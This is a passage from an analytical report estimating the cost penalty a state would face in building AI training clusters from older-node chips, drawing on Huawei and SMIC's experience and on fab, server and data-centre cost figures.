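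Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Logic dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent, or at most 20 percent under the combination of estimates that gives them the largest share.

A more expensive die therefore raises the total cost only a little. If the B200's dies cost twice as much and a fifth of packages failed, the finished chip would cost about 18 percent more.

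### Servers, networks and buildings

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the price of a server with eight H100s at about $190,000, or $250,000 with networking, storage and other items. The larger figure works out to $31,250 per chip, including $7,500 for the items outside the server. A rack of 72 newer Blackwell chips costs $3.9 million on the same basis, or about $54,000 per chip.

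The data center facility adds a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of server capacity costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for construction, power equipment, cooling and land. At $14 per watt, the facility costs about $19,600 for an H100 that accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of a server's power.

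*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that AI chips account for 39 percent of a data centre's cost, mechanical and electrical systems about a third, and networking 13 percent. The foundry that makes the AI chips receives only 2.5 to 3 percent of the total. If it doubled its prices and everyone else charged the same, the data centre would cost about 3 percent more.

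### Eight slow chips for one H100

Nvidia's 12nm V100 has almost exactly an eighth of the H100's peak FP16 speed, so it is a reasonable proxy for a weak chip made on a mature node. At the wafer prices and yields used earlier, a V100 die costs about $120 and an H100 die costs $441, so eight V100 dies cost 2.2 times as much as one H100 die.

An H100 should cost about $2,565 to make, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $3,480 for its successor, the H200. The two chips use the same die, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM instead of 141, which saves $915 at $15 per gigabyte.

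The slow chip could have the same 80 gigabytes of memory as an H100, which would let a developer divide a model among the chips in the same way. It could instead have a proportionate 10 gigabytes, so that eight slow chips have the same total memory as one H100. The smaller memory can work because training runs already split models across many chips, but smaller pieces mean more duplicated data and more traffic between chips.

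| Production cost | H100 | Slow chip, full memory | Slow chip, proportionate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die | $441 | $120 | $120 |
| HBM | $1,200 | $1,200 | $150 |
| Packaging and other parts | $924 | $924 | $924 |
| One chip | $2,565 | $2,244 | $1,194 |
| Chips needed | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Cost of one H100's speed | $2,565 | $17,952 | $9,552 |
| Cost penalty | 1 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The penalty is 7.0 with full memory and 3.7 with proportionate memory, both well above the 2.2 for dies alone. Nvidia sold the V100 with 16 or 32 gigabytes, and those amounts would give penalties of 4.0 and 4.8. A chip with little memory could also use a smaller package. If that saved $200 per chip, the penalty with proportionate memory would drop to 3.1.

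The next table adds the equipment around each chip. It allows $10,000 per chip for the server and network, which is the $7,500 above plus $2,500 for ordinary processors, roughly what Bernstein's figures imply for a Blackwell rack. The slow chip draws 300 watts, and the calculation doubles this to cover the rest of the server, as it does for the H100.

| Cost of one H100's speed | One H100 | Eight slow chips, full memory | Eight slow chips, proportionate memory |
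|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $2,600 | $18,000 | $9,600 |
| Servers and network | $10,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Building, power and cooling | $19,600 | $67,200 | $67,200 |
| Total | $32,200 | $165,200 | $156,800 |
| Cost penalty | 1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Servers and buildings account for most of the total cost, so memory now makes little difference. The building costs 3.4 times as much rather than 8 times, because its size depends on power use and each slow chip uses less power.

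The $80,000 for servers and networking is the most important assumption. A slow chip produces less data per second, so it can share a network link and a host processor with others. If four times as many slow chips could share the same equipment, the penalties would fall to 3.3 and 3.0.

Buildings also outlast servers, so in its model of a large American data centre, Epoch AI charges 24 percent of the cost of servers and networking to each year but only 13 percent of the cost of the building. With those rates and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the penalties are 5.5 and 5.2, or 3.2 and 2.9 with shared equipment. Cheap construction would also raise the penalty slightly, because it shrinks the part of the bill where slow chips do best. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4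 billion in the United States.

All these figures compare production costs, but most H100 owners paid Nvidia's price. At $25,000 per chip, their total would be $54,600 instead of $32,200. A state that made its own slow chips without a profit margin would pay about 3 times as much as those owners did.

Better design saves more than the cost of the dies, because using fewer chips also reduces the memory, packaging and servers needed. The G5 is a simulated 12nm chip from *Defying Moore*, and 1.7 of them would match an H100's peak speed. With 80 gigabytes of memory and the same cost assumptions, the G5's penalty would be about 1.15. If it ran at half the simulated speed, the penalty would be 2.3.

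### Designing for an old node

A chip costs less to design for the old node. The design cost covers engineers' time, design software, licences for ready-made circuits, and masks, which are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. The total is the same whether the factory makes a thousand chips or a million.

Published estimates of chip design costs differ by about a factor of ten. *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022), an article by the chip vendor VBsemi, cites figures from the chip company Marvell that rise from $42.8 million at 28nm to $724 million at 2nm. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) modelled the cost of specialised data-centre chips and estimated $4.3 million for a 28nm deep-learning chip. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) extended that model to 7nm and estimated $35 million for a chip that runs language models.

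| Node | VBsemi, relaying Marvell | *Moonwalk*, deep-learning chip | *Chiplet Cloud* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40nm | – | $3.3 million | – |
| 28nm | $43 million | $4.3 million | – |
| 16nm | – | $8.6 million | – |
| 7nm | $249 million | – | $35 million |
| 5nm | $449 million | – | – |
| 3nm | $581 million | – | – |
| 2nm | $724 million | – | – |

The higher series probably comes from International Business Strategies, which estimates that a 2nm chip costs $725 million to design. Shilov notes in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that the estimate assumes a large chip from a company with no earlier designs to reuse. The total includes $314 million for software and $154 million for checking the design. SemiAnalysis considers widely quoted design costs far too high. The *Moonwalk* chips are at the low extreme of design costs because they repeat one small circuit many times,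 so engineers need to lay it out only once.

A state starting from nothing would probably pay closer to the higher figures, especially for software, though it would incur much of the software cost at any node. Mask and physical layout costs depend more on the node. Khazraee and colleagues put a set of masks at $2.25 million for 28nm and $5.7 million for 16nm, and the labour for laying out each logic gate doubles from 28nm to 16nm.

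### When an older node is cheapest overall

*Moonwalk* predicts in its subtitle that "accelerators will use old silicon". For each node from 250nm to 16nm, Khazraee and colleagues designed the cheapest server they could, varying the die size, voltage and number of chips. They then added the design cost to the cost of owning and powering the servers. A small operator does best with an old node because it has too little work to recover the cost of designing for a new one.

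These figures measure the amount of work by what it would cost on ordinary processors. For bitcoin mining, a 250nm chip becomes worth designing when the work would cost $610,000 on graphics processors. As the work grows, the cheapest choice moves to newer nodes, reaching 28nm at $1.9 billion and 16nm at $5.6 billion. For video conversion, 180nm is best between $3.2 million and $160 million. For deep learning, nodes older than 40nm are too slow to meet the required response time, and 40nm is best up to $326 million.

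These thresholds seem very large because specialised chips were much cheaper to run than the graphics processor in the comparison. A 28nm deep-learning chip did the same work for about one four-hundredth of the cost. The thresholds, in chips, are the extra design cost of 16nm divided by its savings per unit of work.

| 16nm compared with 28nm | Bitcoin mining | Video conversion | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
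| Cost of ownership at 28nm relative to 16nm, without design | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Cost of the work on ordinary processors at break-even | $5.6 billion | $127 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 16nm chips at break-even | 7,900 | 27,000 | 11,000 |
| Cost of owning those chips' servers | $3.3 million | $7.5 million | $2.9 million |

16nm breaks even for deep learning after about 11,000 chips, which fit on fewer than a hundred wafers. That volume would probably be smaller today, because 16nm wafers now cost much less than the $11,100 the study assumed.

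Memory also narrowed the cost gap between nodes in the video results. Each 16nm video chip needed nine memory chips to keep it supplied with data, and their price didn't fall when the processor used a smaller node. Moving from 28nm to 16nm therefore saved less for video than for bitcoin mining, which needs no external memory.

The same method can compare the H100 with the slow 12nm chip. Suppose design costs $449 million at 5nm and $100 million at 12nm, where the 12nm figure is a guess between the published ones. The extra $349 million pays for itself after about 50,000 H100-equivalents if owners count only the production cost of chips with proportionate memory, or about 2,800 if they also count servers and buildings. If the 12nm chip were as good as the simulated G5, the second figure would rise to about 73,000. If design costs are a tenth as high, all three volumes are a tenth as large.

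*DCRA* (2023), a paper on a chip for irregular workloads, reports that high mask costs make each wafer 18 times as expensive in a run of 100 wafers as in a run of 100,000. That ratio implies a fixed cost equal to the price of about 1,700 wafers. Matching 100,000 H100s with V100s takes about 19,000 wafers, so the fixed cost would add about 9 percent to the wafer bill.

A state outside an agreement can't choose the newer node, and its rivals may pay less per chip for design. Epoch AI assumes shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips, so even a $449 million design cost comes to less than $100 per chip. The state's $100 million design cost, spread over 800,000 slow chips, would be $125 per chip, or $1,000 per H100-equivalent.

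### Doing without HBM

The examples so far assume that the state can buy HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three major suppliers as effectively sold out and the shortage as likely to last through 2027. American export controls also bar these suppliers from selling HBM to China.

If the state could buy some HBM at three times the normal price, the penalty for eight slow chips with their servers and buildings would rise from 5.1 to 5.7 with full memory and stay at about 4.9 with proportionate memory. A high price is therefore tolerable, and the greater risk is that the state can't get enough HBM at any price.

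A slow chip can use ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The V100's HBM delivers 900 gigabytes per second, while Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a 12nm gaming card, gets 616 from 11 gigabytes of graphics memory. A V100 training BERT spent 25 percent of its time on work limited by memory bandwidth. With the slower memory, that part would take 1.46 times as long and the whole job 1.12 times as long. The state would need 12 percent more chips, which would raise the penalty from 4.9 to about 5.4. Chips without HBM can also use simpler packaging, which would offset some of that increase.

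A better-designed chip loses more speed with graphics memory because it has more arithmetic units to supply with data. On the V100's mix of work, a chip with the G5's peak speed would run 4.0 times as fast as a V100 if it had the H100's memory, which delivers 3,350 gigabytes per second. With the graphics memory, it would run only 1.8 times as fast. The state would then need more than twice as many chips, and the penalty would rise from 1.15 to about 2.5. The actual loss might be smaller, since in simulation Galileo's predecessor trained only 8 percent more slowly with half the bandwidth.

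Designers can also put more memory on the processor itself. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that language models are already leading designers of specialised chips to use larger on-chip memories. But even a large die designed around on-chip memory holds only hundreds of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes of HBM. At 12nm, any added memory also takes space from arithmetic units, which are already scarce.

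## What China has paid to make AI chips without the best equipment

China has built a large AI chip industry even though export controls keep it from buying the best chipmaking machines. Its leading designer, Huawei, sells AI chips under the name Ascend, and its leading foundry, SMIC, can make them on 7nm-class processes, which fall between the mature and leading-edge nodes. The prices of these chips provide a check on estimates that otherwise rest on models and simulations.

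### Printing 7nm circuits with older machines

Leading foundries print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. According to heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, the Dutch manufacturer ASML may sell China only older machines that use 193 nm light. SMIC compensates by exposing the same layer repeatedly, apparently up to four times.

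In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's newest process, and worked out how SMIC forms the chip's smallest features. SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart, coats both sides of each line with a thin film and then removes the original line, leaving two lines of film in its place. Repeating these steps leaves four lines, 32 nm apart. Each extra step takes machine time and has to line up with the steps before it.

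SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, a TSMC process in the 7nm class. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds that N+3 is much less dense than commercial 5nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 costs more than N6, but don't say how much more.

*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) estimates that printing for a 5nm process would cost 55 to 60 percent more without extreme ultraviolet light. Printing is about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, so the wafer would cost roughly 20 percent more, before counting defective chips.

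Estimates of SMIC's yield vary widely. In 2023 some commentators put it at 10 percent for a phone chip. Patel and colleagues called that nonsense, citing Chinese sources who reported 0.14 defects per square centimetre, about twice TSMC's rate. At that rate, 82 percent of 140-square-millimetre phone chips would work if defects were scattered randomly.

A 10 percent yield on the same chip would imply 1.6 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only about one in 700 400-square-millimetre dies would work, and Huawei could hardly mass-produce its latest AI chips, which use SMIC dies of that size. The yield must now be far better than 10 percent, though the figure of 0.14 was hearsay and is three years old.

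The next table applies the two defect rates to three Huawei dies. The last column also assumes that SMIC's wafers cost 20 percent more.

| Die | Yield at TSMC's rate | Yield at SMIC's rate | Cost of a working SMIC die relative to TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 140 mm² | 91% | 82% | 1.3 |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 76% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 63% | 39% | 1.9 |

Die size explains some of the disagreement. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe SMIC's 7nm yields as poor, partly because Ascend dies are large. The same factory can get good yields on smaller phone chips. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950, a change Epoch AI attributes to yield.

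### Ascend chips and Nvidia's

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has a peak 16-bit speed of about 780 trillion FLOP/s, or 79 percent of the H100's. It uses 1,330 square millimetres of silicon, compared with the H100's 815. Per square millimetre, it is half as fast as the H100 but 1.6 times as fast as Nvidia's own 7nm chip, the A100 of 2020, so Huawei's designers have made up for part of the older process's disadvantage.

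Huawei's 910C lags further behind Nvidia's H100 in real workloads than it does on paper. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, about a quarter below the 79 percent on paper. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) attributes the shortfall to software that malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips.

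The newer Ascend 950 has a lower peak speed than the 910C because Huawei used 40 percent less silicon in it. Its two versions have the same processor, but the 950PR probably uses a form of ordinary memory, while the 950DT has HBM. RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) gave a price of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan for the 950PR in March. Reuters reported that by September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for the 950DT.

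| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP8 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,600 | 4,000 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Price | $7,500–10,400 | over $37,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Price per trillion FLOP/s | $7.50–10.40 | over $37 | $12.60 | $8.90 |

For the same peak FP8 speed, the 950DT costs at least 4.2 times as much as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI calculated a ratio of 3.4, but it assumed a price of $20,000 and compared the chips in FP4, a 4-bit format in which the B300 is especially fast. At the September price, the FP4 ratio would be 6.3.

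The 950PR costs about the same per FLOP/s as the B300. It has the same processor as the 950DT, so most of the price difference between the two versions must come from memory and scarcity. Timing accounts for some of it, because the 950DT's price rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, an increase Reuters links to the soaring cost of HBM. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) puts the increase at 60 percent.

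Nvidia charges several times what its chips cost to make, so chips with equal prices can have different production costs. The earlier estimate of $6,400 to produce a B200 works out to $1.40 per trillion FLOP/s in FP8. Unless Huawei sells the 950PR at a loss, it costs at most 5 to 7 times as much to make per trillion FLOP/s.

### CloudMatrix and the NVL72

Huawei also makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of the 910Cs, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips. The speeds in the table come from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, and the prices come from ChinaTalk. The lower figure for the CloudMatrix's power use comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

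| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 300,000 | 180,000 | 1.7 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559–600 | 145 | 3.9–4.1 |
| Price | $8 million | $2.6 million | 3.1 |
| Watts per trillion FLOP/s | 1.9–2.0 | 0.8 | 2.3–2.5 |
| Price per trillion FLOP/s | $26.70 | $14.40 | 1.8 |

The penalty on hardware alone is a factor of 1.8. ChinaTalk gives a margin of error of about 10 percent on the prices, so the factor could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3.

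Including the cost of buildings and electricity changes the comparison. ChinaTalk estimates the cost of building a 400-megawatt data centre and running it for three years in each country. That much power can run 2,154 NVL72s but only 520 CloudMatrix systems. The last column of the table below shows the cost of the Nvidia systems with Chinese construction, electricity and labour costs, to separate the effect of the chips from that of the country.

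| | CloudMatrix, China | NVL72, United States | NVL72 at Chinese costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $4.16 billion | $5.60 billion | $5.60 billion |
| Construction | $2.40 billion | $4.00 billion | $2.40 billion |
| Electricity and staff | $0.38 billion | $0.78 billion | $0.38 billion |
| Total | $6.94 billion | $10.38 billion | $8.38 billion |
| Peak 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 1.56 × 10²⁰ | 3.88 × 10²⁰ | 3.88 × 10²⁰ |
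| Cost per trillion FLOP/s | $44.50 | $26.80 | $21.60 |

A unit of peak speed costs 1.7 times as much in the Chinese data centre as in the American one. If both were in China, the ratio would be 2.1. It would rise to 2.7 if the CloudMatrix also lost a quarter of its relative speed in use, as DeepSeek's experience with the 910C suggests.

ChinaTalk's own measure is more favorable to Huawei. It assumes that a training run performs 200 operations for every byte read from memory, so memory bandwidth limits both systems. The CloudMatrix has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed, and by this measure a dollar spent in China buys 77 percent as much computing as a dollar spent in America. But the measure leaves out the speed that Huawei's systems lose to software and networking.

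The same totals suggest that American H200 chips would be worth more to China for their energy efficiency than for their price. ChinaTalk assumes that a server of eight H200s costs $450,000. At that price, the chips would deliver about a quarter less computing per dollar than the CloudMatrix, but 1.8 times as much for the same power. IFP, however, compares the prices of chips rather than whole servers, and finds that the H200 gives 16 percent more processing per dollar than the 910C.

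None of these prices reflects SMIC's production costs. Patel and colleagues note that every 910B and 910C that investigators had taken apart by April 2025 contained dies from TSMC. Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through another company despite the sanctions. If that money paid for all 2.9 million dies TSMC is thought to have supplied, each die cost about $170.

The two dies in a 910C would then account for $340 of the roughly $20,800 that a CloudMatrix costs per chip. Replacing them with SMIC dies at 1.9 times the cost would add about $310, or 1.5 percent. Using Chinese logic dies would therefore barely raise the system's price, but Chinese memory is much harder to get.

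### Who pays the difference

The state pays some of the cost before any chip is sold. According to Patel and colleagues, China's third national chip fund, Big Fund III, put $2 billion into CXMT, the country's main memory maker. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, or more than $14,000 for each of the 507,000 Ascend chips it shipped that year, although the equipment will last for years and also make other chips.

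Chinese customers also pay. IFP expects the government to sustain demand for domestic chips through procurement rules and restrictions on foreign chips. Buyers who would prefer Nvidia's chips then bear part of the extra cost, and their share doesn't appear in any budget as a subsidy.

Cheap electricity for data centres that use domestic chips would do little to close the gap. In ChinaTalk's example, three years of electricity cost about $350 million, or 5 percent of the total, so halving the electricity price would save 2.5 percent. A CloudMatrix owner would need a discount of about 60 percent on electricity to match the NVL72's electricity cost per FLOP.

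### Plenty of dies, fewer finished chips

Forecasts of Chinese output can look contradictory because some count dies and others count finished chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even at a yield of 39 percent, 20,000 wafers a month would provide about 7.5 million 910C dies a year, enough for more than 3.7 million chips.

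The obstacle was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the available dies, but they expected CXMT to supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that Bloomberg's sources gave a target of 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies around the same time.

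Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half will be 950PRs, which don't need HBM. Another 430,000 will be 910Cs using stockpiled or smuggled memory. The other 320,000 will be 950DTs, about 240,000 of them with Chinese HBM, which is close to what Patel and colleagues had forecast. Huawei increased its output mainly by designing the 950PR to use memory it could get.

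SMIC's capacity may be a tighter constraint than expected. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider foundry capacity a more immediate problem than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC was running at 93.7 percent of capacity and planned to charge more for wafers. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the government has directed SMIC to license its two newest 7nm processes to the Hua Hong group, so Hua Hong's factories may eventually add to the supply.

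China is falling behind Nvidia in AI chip output. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. McGuire made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories and still found that its output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. IFP expected all of China's AI chip production to reach only 1 to 2 percent of America's in 2026.

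A falling share hurts a country in a race, but the absolute number would matter more under an agreement that capped its members' training runs. The Colossus data centre discussed earlier had 200,000 AI chips. Huawei's 2026 production alone would have several times that capacity, if the chips could be brought together and made to work reliably.

The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half of the year's estimated supply, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At the September price, they would cost about $6 billion and provide about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models and still relies largely on Nvidia's for training.

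### Stacked chips at 14nm and the step down to 28nm

Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking circuits. Its LogicFolding technique splits a processor across dies bonded face to face, which shortens the wires and fits more transistors into the same footprint. According to Ahmad and Wagner's description of Huawei's roadmap, phone processor cores have run at 3.1 and 3.39 GHz in laboratory tests, compared with 2.75 GHz in the chip on sale. Huawei is targeting 5 GHz for 2031, and Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding before 2030. Stacking doesn't reduce the amount of silicon needed, because every layer still has to come from a wafer.

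Another approach is to make the processor at 14nm and stack ordinary memory on top of it, which would avoid both 7nm manufacturing and HBM. According to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, 3D designs were a main theme of an AI computing conference in Beijing in September.

Faster memory can't replace missing arithmetic units, however. Even with infinitely fast memory, Nvidia's V100 would train BERT only 1.33 times as fast as it does now. A 12nm chip with the G5's peak speed would gain more from unlimited bandwidth, running at most 5.5 times as fast as a V100, up from 4.0 times with the H100's HBM. Stacked memory could be a good substitute for HBM in such a chip, but a claim that the chip matches a 4nm chip in training would need measured training times, not just a bandwidth figure.

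China's extra costs at 7nm don't carry over directly to 28nm, where manufacturing is easier and the chips are much worse. SMIC's extra wafer costs come from using old machines to print lines 32 nm apart. The same machines can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure, so a 28nm factory would avoid most of the repeated patterning and probably have better yields.

Power is the larger problem. By TSMC's figures, the same circuit draws about nine times as much power at 28nm as at 7nm. If the hardware for a 28nm version of the CloudMatrix data centre cost the same, but the system needed nine times the power for the same speed, construction and electricity would rise from $2.75 billion to about $25 billion. The total cost would be 8.6 times that of NVL72s of equal speed in China. At 12nm, where power roughly doubles, it would be 2.9 times. The true figures would be higher, since a system with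 less capable chips also needs more chips, memory and servers.

Rental prices offer a rough check on the cost of computing at 12nm, the process used for the V100. IFP lists a V100 server at $3.76 an hour for about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, and an H200 server at $22.58 for about 8,000 trillion at 16 bits. The V100 therefore costs 1.3 times as much per operation, or 2.7 times if the H200 runs FP8. The V100 price is for machines bought years ago, so a state making similar chips today would probably face a larger gap.

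China has also had foreign supplies that a state outside an agreement might lack. SMIC and CXMT bought tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment, much of it American, Dutch or Japanese, and still import specialised chemicals. Huawei got its early dies from Taiwan and most of its HBM from South Korea. Without those supplies, a state might be unable to make the chips even if it could afford the extra cost that China has paid.

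## Whether a state budget could absorb the penalty

At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 702,000 H100-hours, which cost about $1.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. At the same price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.4 billion.

### Updating the hourly price

Two dollars an hour is now too low a price for renting an H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $2.95 on 28 November. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53, well above what customers were paying. The rental index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, but was still at $2.80 in March 2026.

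Prices inside China are similar. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) reports a price of 16.5 yuan, roughly $2.50, for an hour of one H100's computing power. The index mixes Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, so it doesn't show what Chinese chips cost on their own.

The table multiplies the November price by penalties of 3, 10 and 33. A penalty of 3 is near the bottom of the range for 12nm chips when servers and buildings are included, 10 is plausible for 28nm chips, and 33 applies to much older nodes.

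| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at $2 an hour | $1.4 million | $140 million | $1.4 billion |
| H100s at $2.95 an hour | $2.1 million | $207 million | $2.1 billion |
| Penalty of 3 | $6.2 million | $621 million | $6.2 billion |
| Penalty of 10 | $21 million | $2.1 billion | $21 billion |
| Penalty of 33 | $68 million | $6.8 billion | $68 billion |

Even with the largest penalty, 10²⁴ FLOP of compute costs less than a modern fighter jet, but at 10²⁷ FLOP the same penalty costs more than most countries spend on their armed forces in a year.

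These rental figures are too high because they include profit for Nvidia and the cloud company, but too low because they cover only the hours used. A state outside an agreement would have to pay for a whole cluster, and possibly a factory, before its first run.

### Building the cluster

The state would need about 29,000 H100s, or 231,000 chips like Nvidia's 12nm V100, to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

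The table adds a rough estimate for 28nm. It assumes that a 28nm die the size of the V100's would run at half the speed and use 4.4 times as much energy per operation, the ratio between the two nodes in TSMC's figures. The costs use the earlier estimates for chips, servers and buildings, and assume a small amount of memory on each slow chip. The lower end of each range assumes that four times as many slow chips can share the same servers and network.

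| 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | H100 (4nm) | V100-class chip (12nm) | Similar chip at 28nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 29,000 | 231,000 | 463,000 |
| Wafers, at 0.1 defects per cm² | 700 | 5,500 | 11,000 |
| Power, with servers and cooling | 47 MW | 158 MW | 697 MW |
| Electricity for the run, at 5 to 15 cents | $6–17 million | $19–57 million | $84–251 million |
| Chips, servers and buildings | $0.9 billion | $2.8–4.5 billion | $10–14 billion |

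At market prices, the 12nm wafers would cost only $22 million to $32 million. Electricity for the run is also a small part of the total. Servers and buildings account for most of the cost, and the buildings become very expensive at 28nm because they need much more power and cooling capacity.

Over three years, the state could use the cluster for eleven runs of this size, so each run's share of the construction cost at 12nm would be $260 million to $410 million. If the state allowed a year for the run instead of 100 days, it would need only 63,000 chips at 12nm, and the cluster would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion.

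A run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs ten times as much of everything. A cluster of 12nm chips would cost $28 billion to $45 billion for a 100-day run, or $8 billion to $12 billion for a year-long one. The estimates also assume that hundreds of thousands of slow chips can work together at 40 percent utilisation. At 20 percent utilisation, the state would need twice as many chips.

### Why a small fab is expensive

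A state that can't buy wafers also needs a chip factory, or fab. EDB's *UMC announces new 22nm wafer fab in Singapore* gives a price of $5 billion for a 22/28nm fab with a first-phase capacity of 30,000 wafers a month. With the right equipment, a fab that size could process the 5,500 wafers for the 12nm cluster in less than six days.

Fabs are normally this large. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* uses 400,000 wafers a year as its base case for a 28nm plant. A state that wanted only AI chips for one cluster could manage with 1,000 wafers a month, which would supply the 12nm cluster in about six months and the 28nm cluster in eleven. But a plant with a thirtieth of the capacity would cost far more than a thirtieth as much.

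The main reason is that even the smallest fab needs at least one of every machine. A modern scanner can print about 250 wafers an hour. If each wafer passes through it 40 times, a plant making 1,000 wafers a month keeps one scanner busy for 160 hours, less than a quarter of the month. A plant making 30,000 wafers needs seven scanners and keeps them busy almost all the time. The small plant therefore buys over four times as many scanners per wafer, or almost nine times as many if it keeps a spare. The same problem applies to the machines that etch, coat, clean and inspect.

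Safety margins also take up a larger share of a small plant's budget. Silicon Saxony's *Why are semiconductor factories so expensive* explains that a power failure or a missing gas can ruin millions of euros' worth of wafers and stop production for weeks. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, built two small backup power plants for its Dresden site.

Staffing doesn't shrink in proportion to output either. AnandTech's *TSMC Establishes Joint Venture to Build 12nm/16nm Fab in Europe* describes another Dresden plant, with 2,000 workers for 40,000 wafers a month. If a plant making 1,000 wafers a month needed 400 people to cover every process and shift, it would use eight times as much labour per wafer.

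A small 28nm line making 1,000 wafers a month would cost roughly $650 million to $2.1 billion. The lower figure scales down the $5 billion cost of UMC's plant using a rule of thumb that an industrial plant's cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6. The higher figure assumes that 40 percent of UMC's cost is a minimum for any 28nm plant. Spread over five years of production, the small line would cost $11,000 to $35,000 per wafer, compared with $2,800 at UMC's plant.

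A 12nm or 14nm line would cost more. Blackridge Research's *List of Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World (2026)* puts GlobalFoundries' 12nm and 14nm plant in New York State at over $15 billion for 400,000 wafers a year, which is 2.7 times UMC's cost for the same capacity. Multiplying the 28nm estimates by that ratio gives $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion. The cost may be towards the lower end, since CSET's estimate of the investment per wafer at 16/12nm was less than a third of the GlobalFoundries figure.

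| Cost of a programme for 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 12nm | 28nm |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and buildings | $2.8–4.5 billion | $10.3–13.7 billion |
| Small fab | $1.8–5.6 billion | $0.7–2.1 billion |
| Chip design | $0.1 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Electricity for one run | $0.02–0.06 billion | $0.08–0.25 billion |
| Total | $5–10 billion | $11–16 billion |

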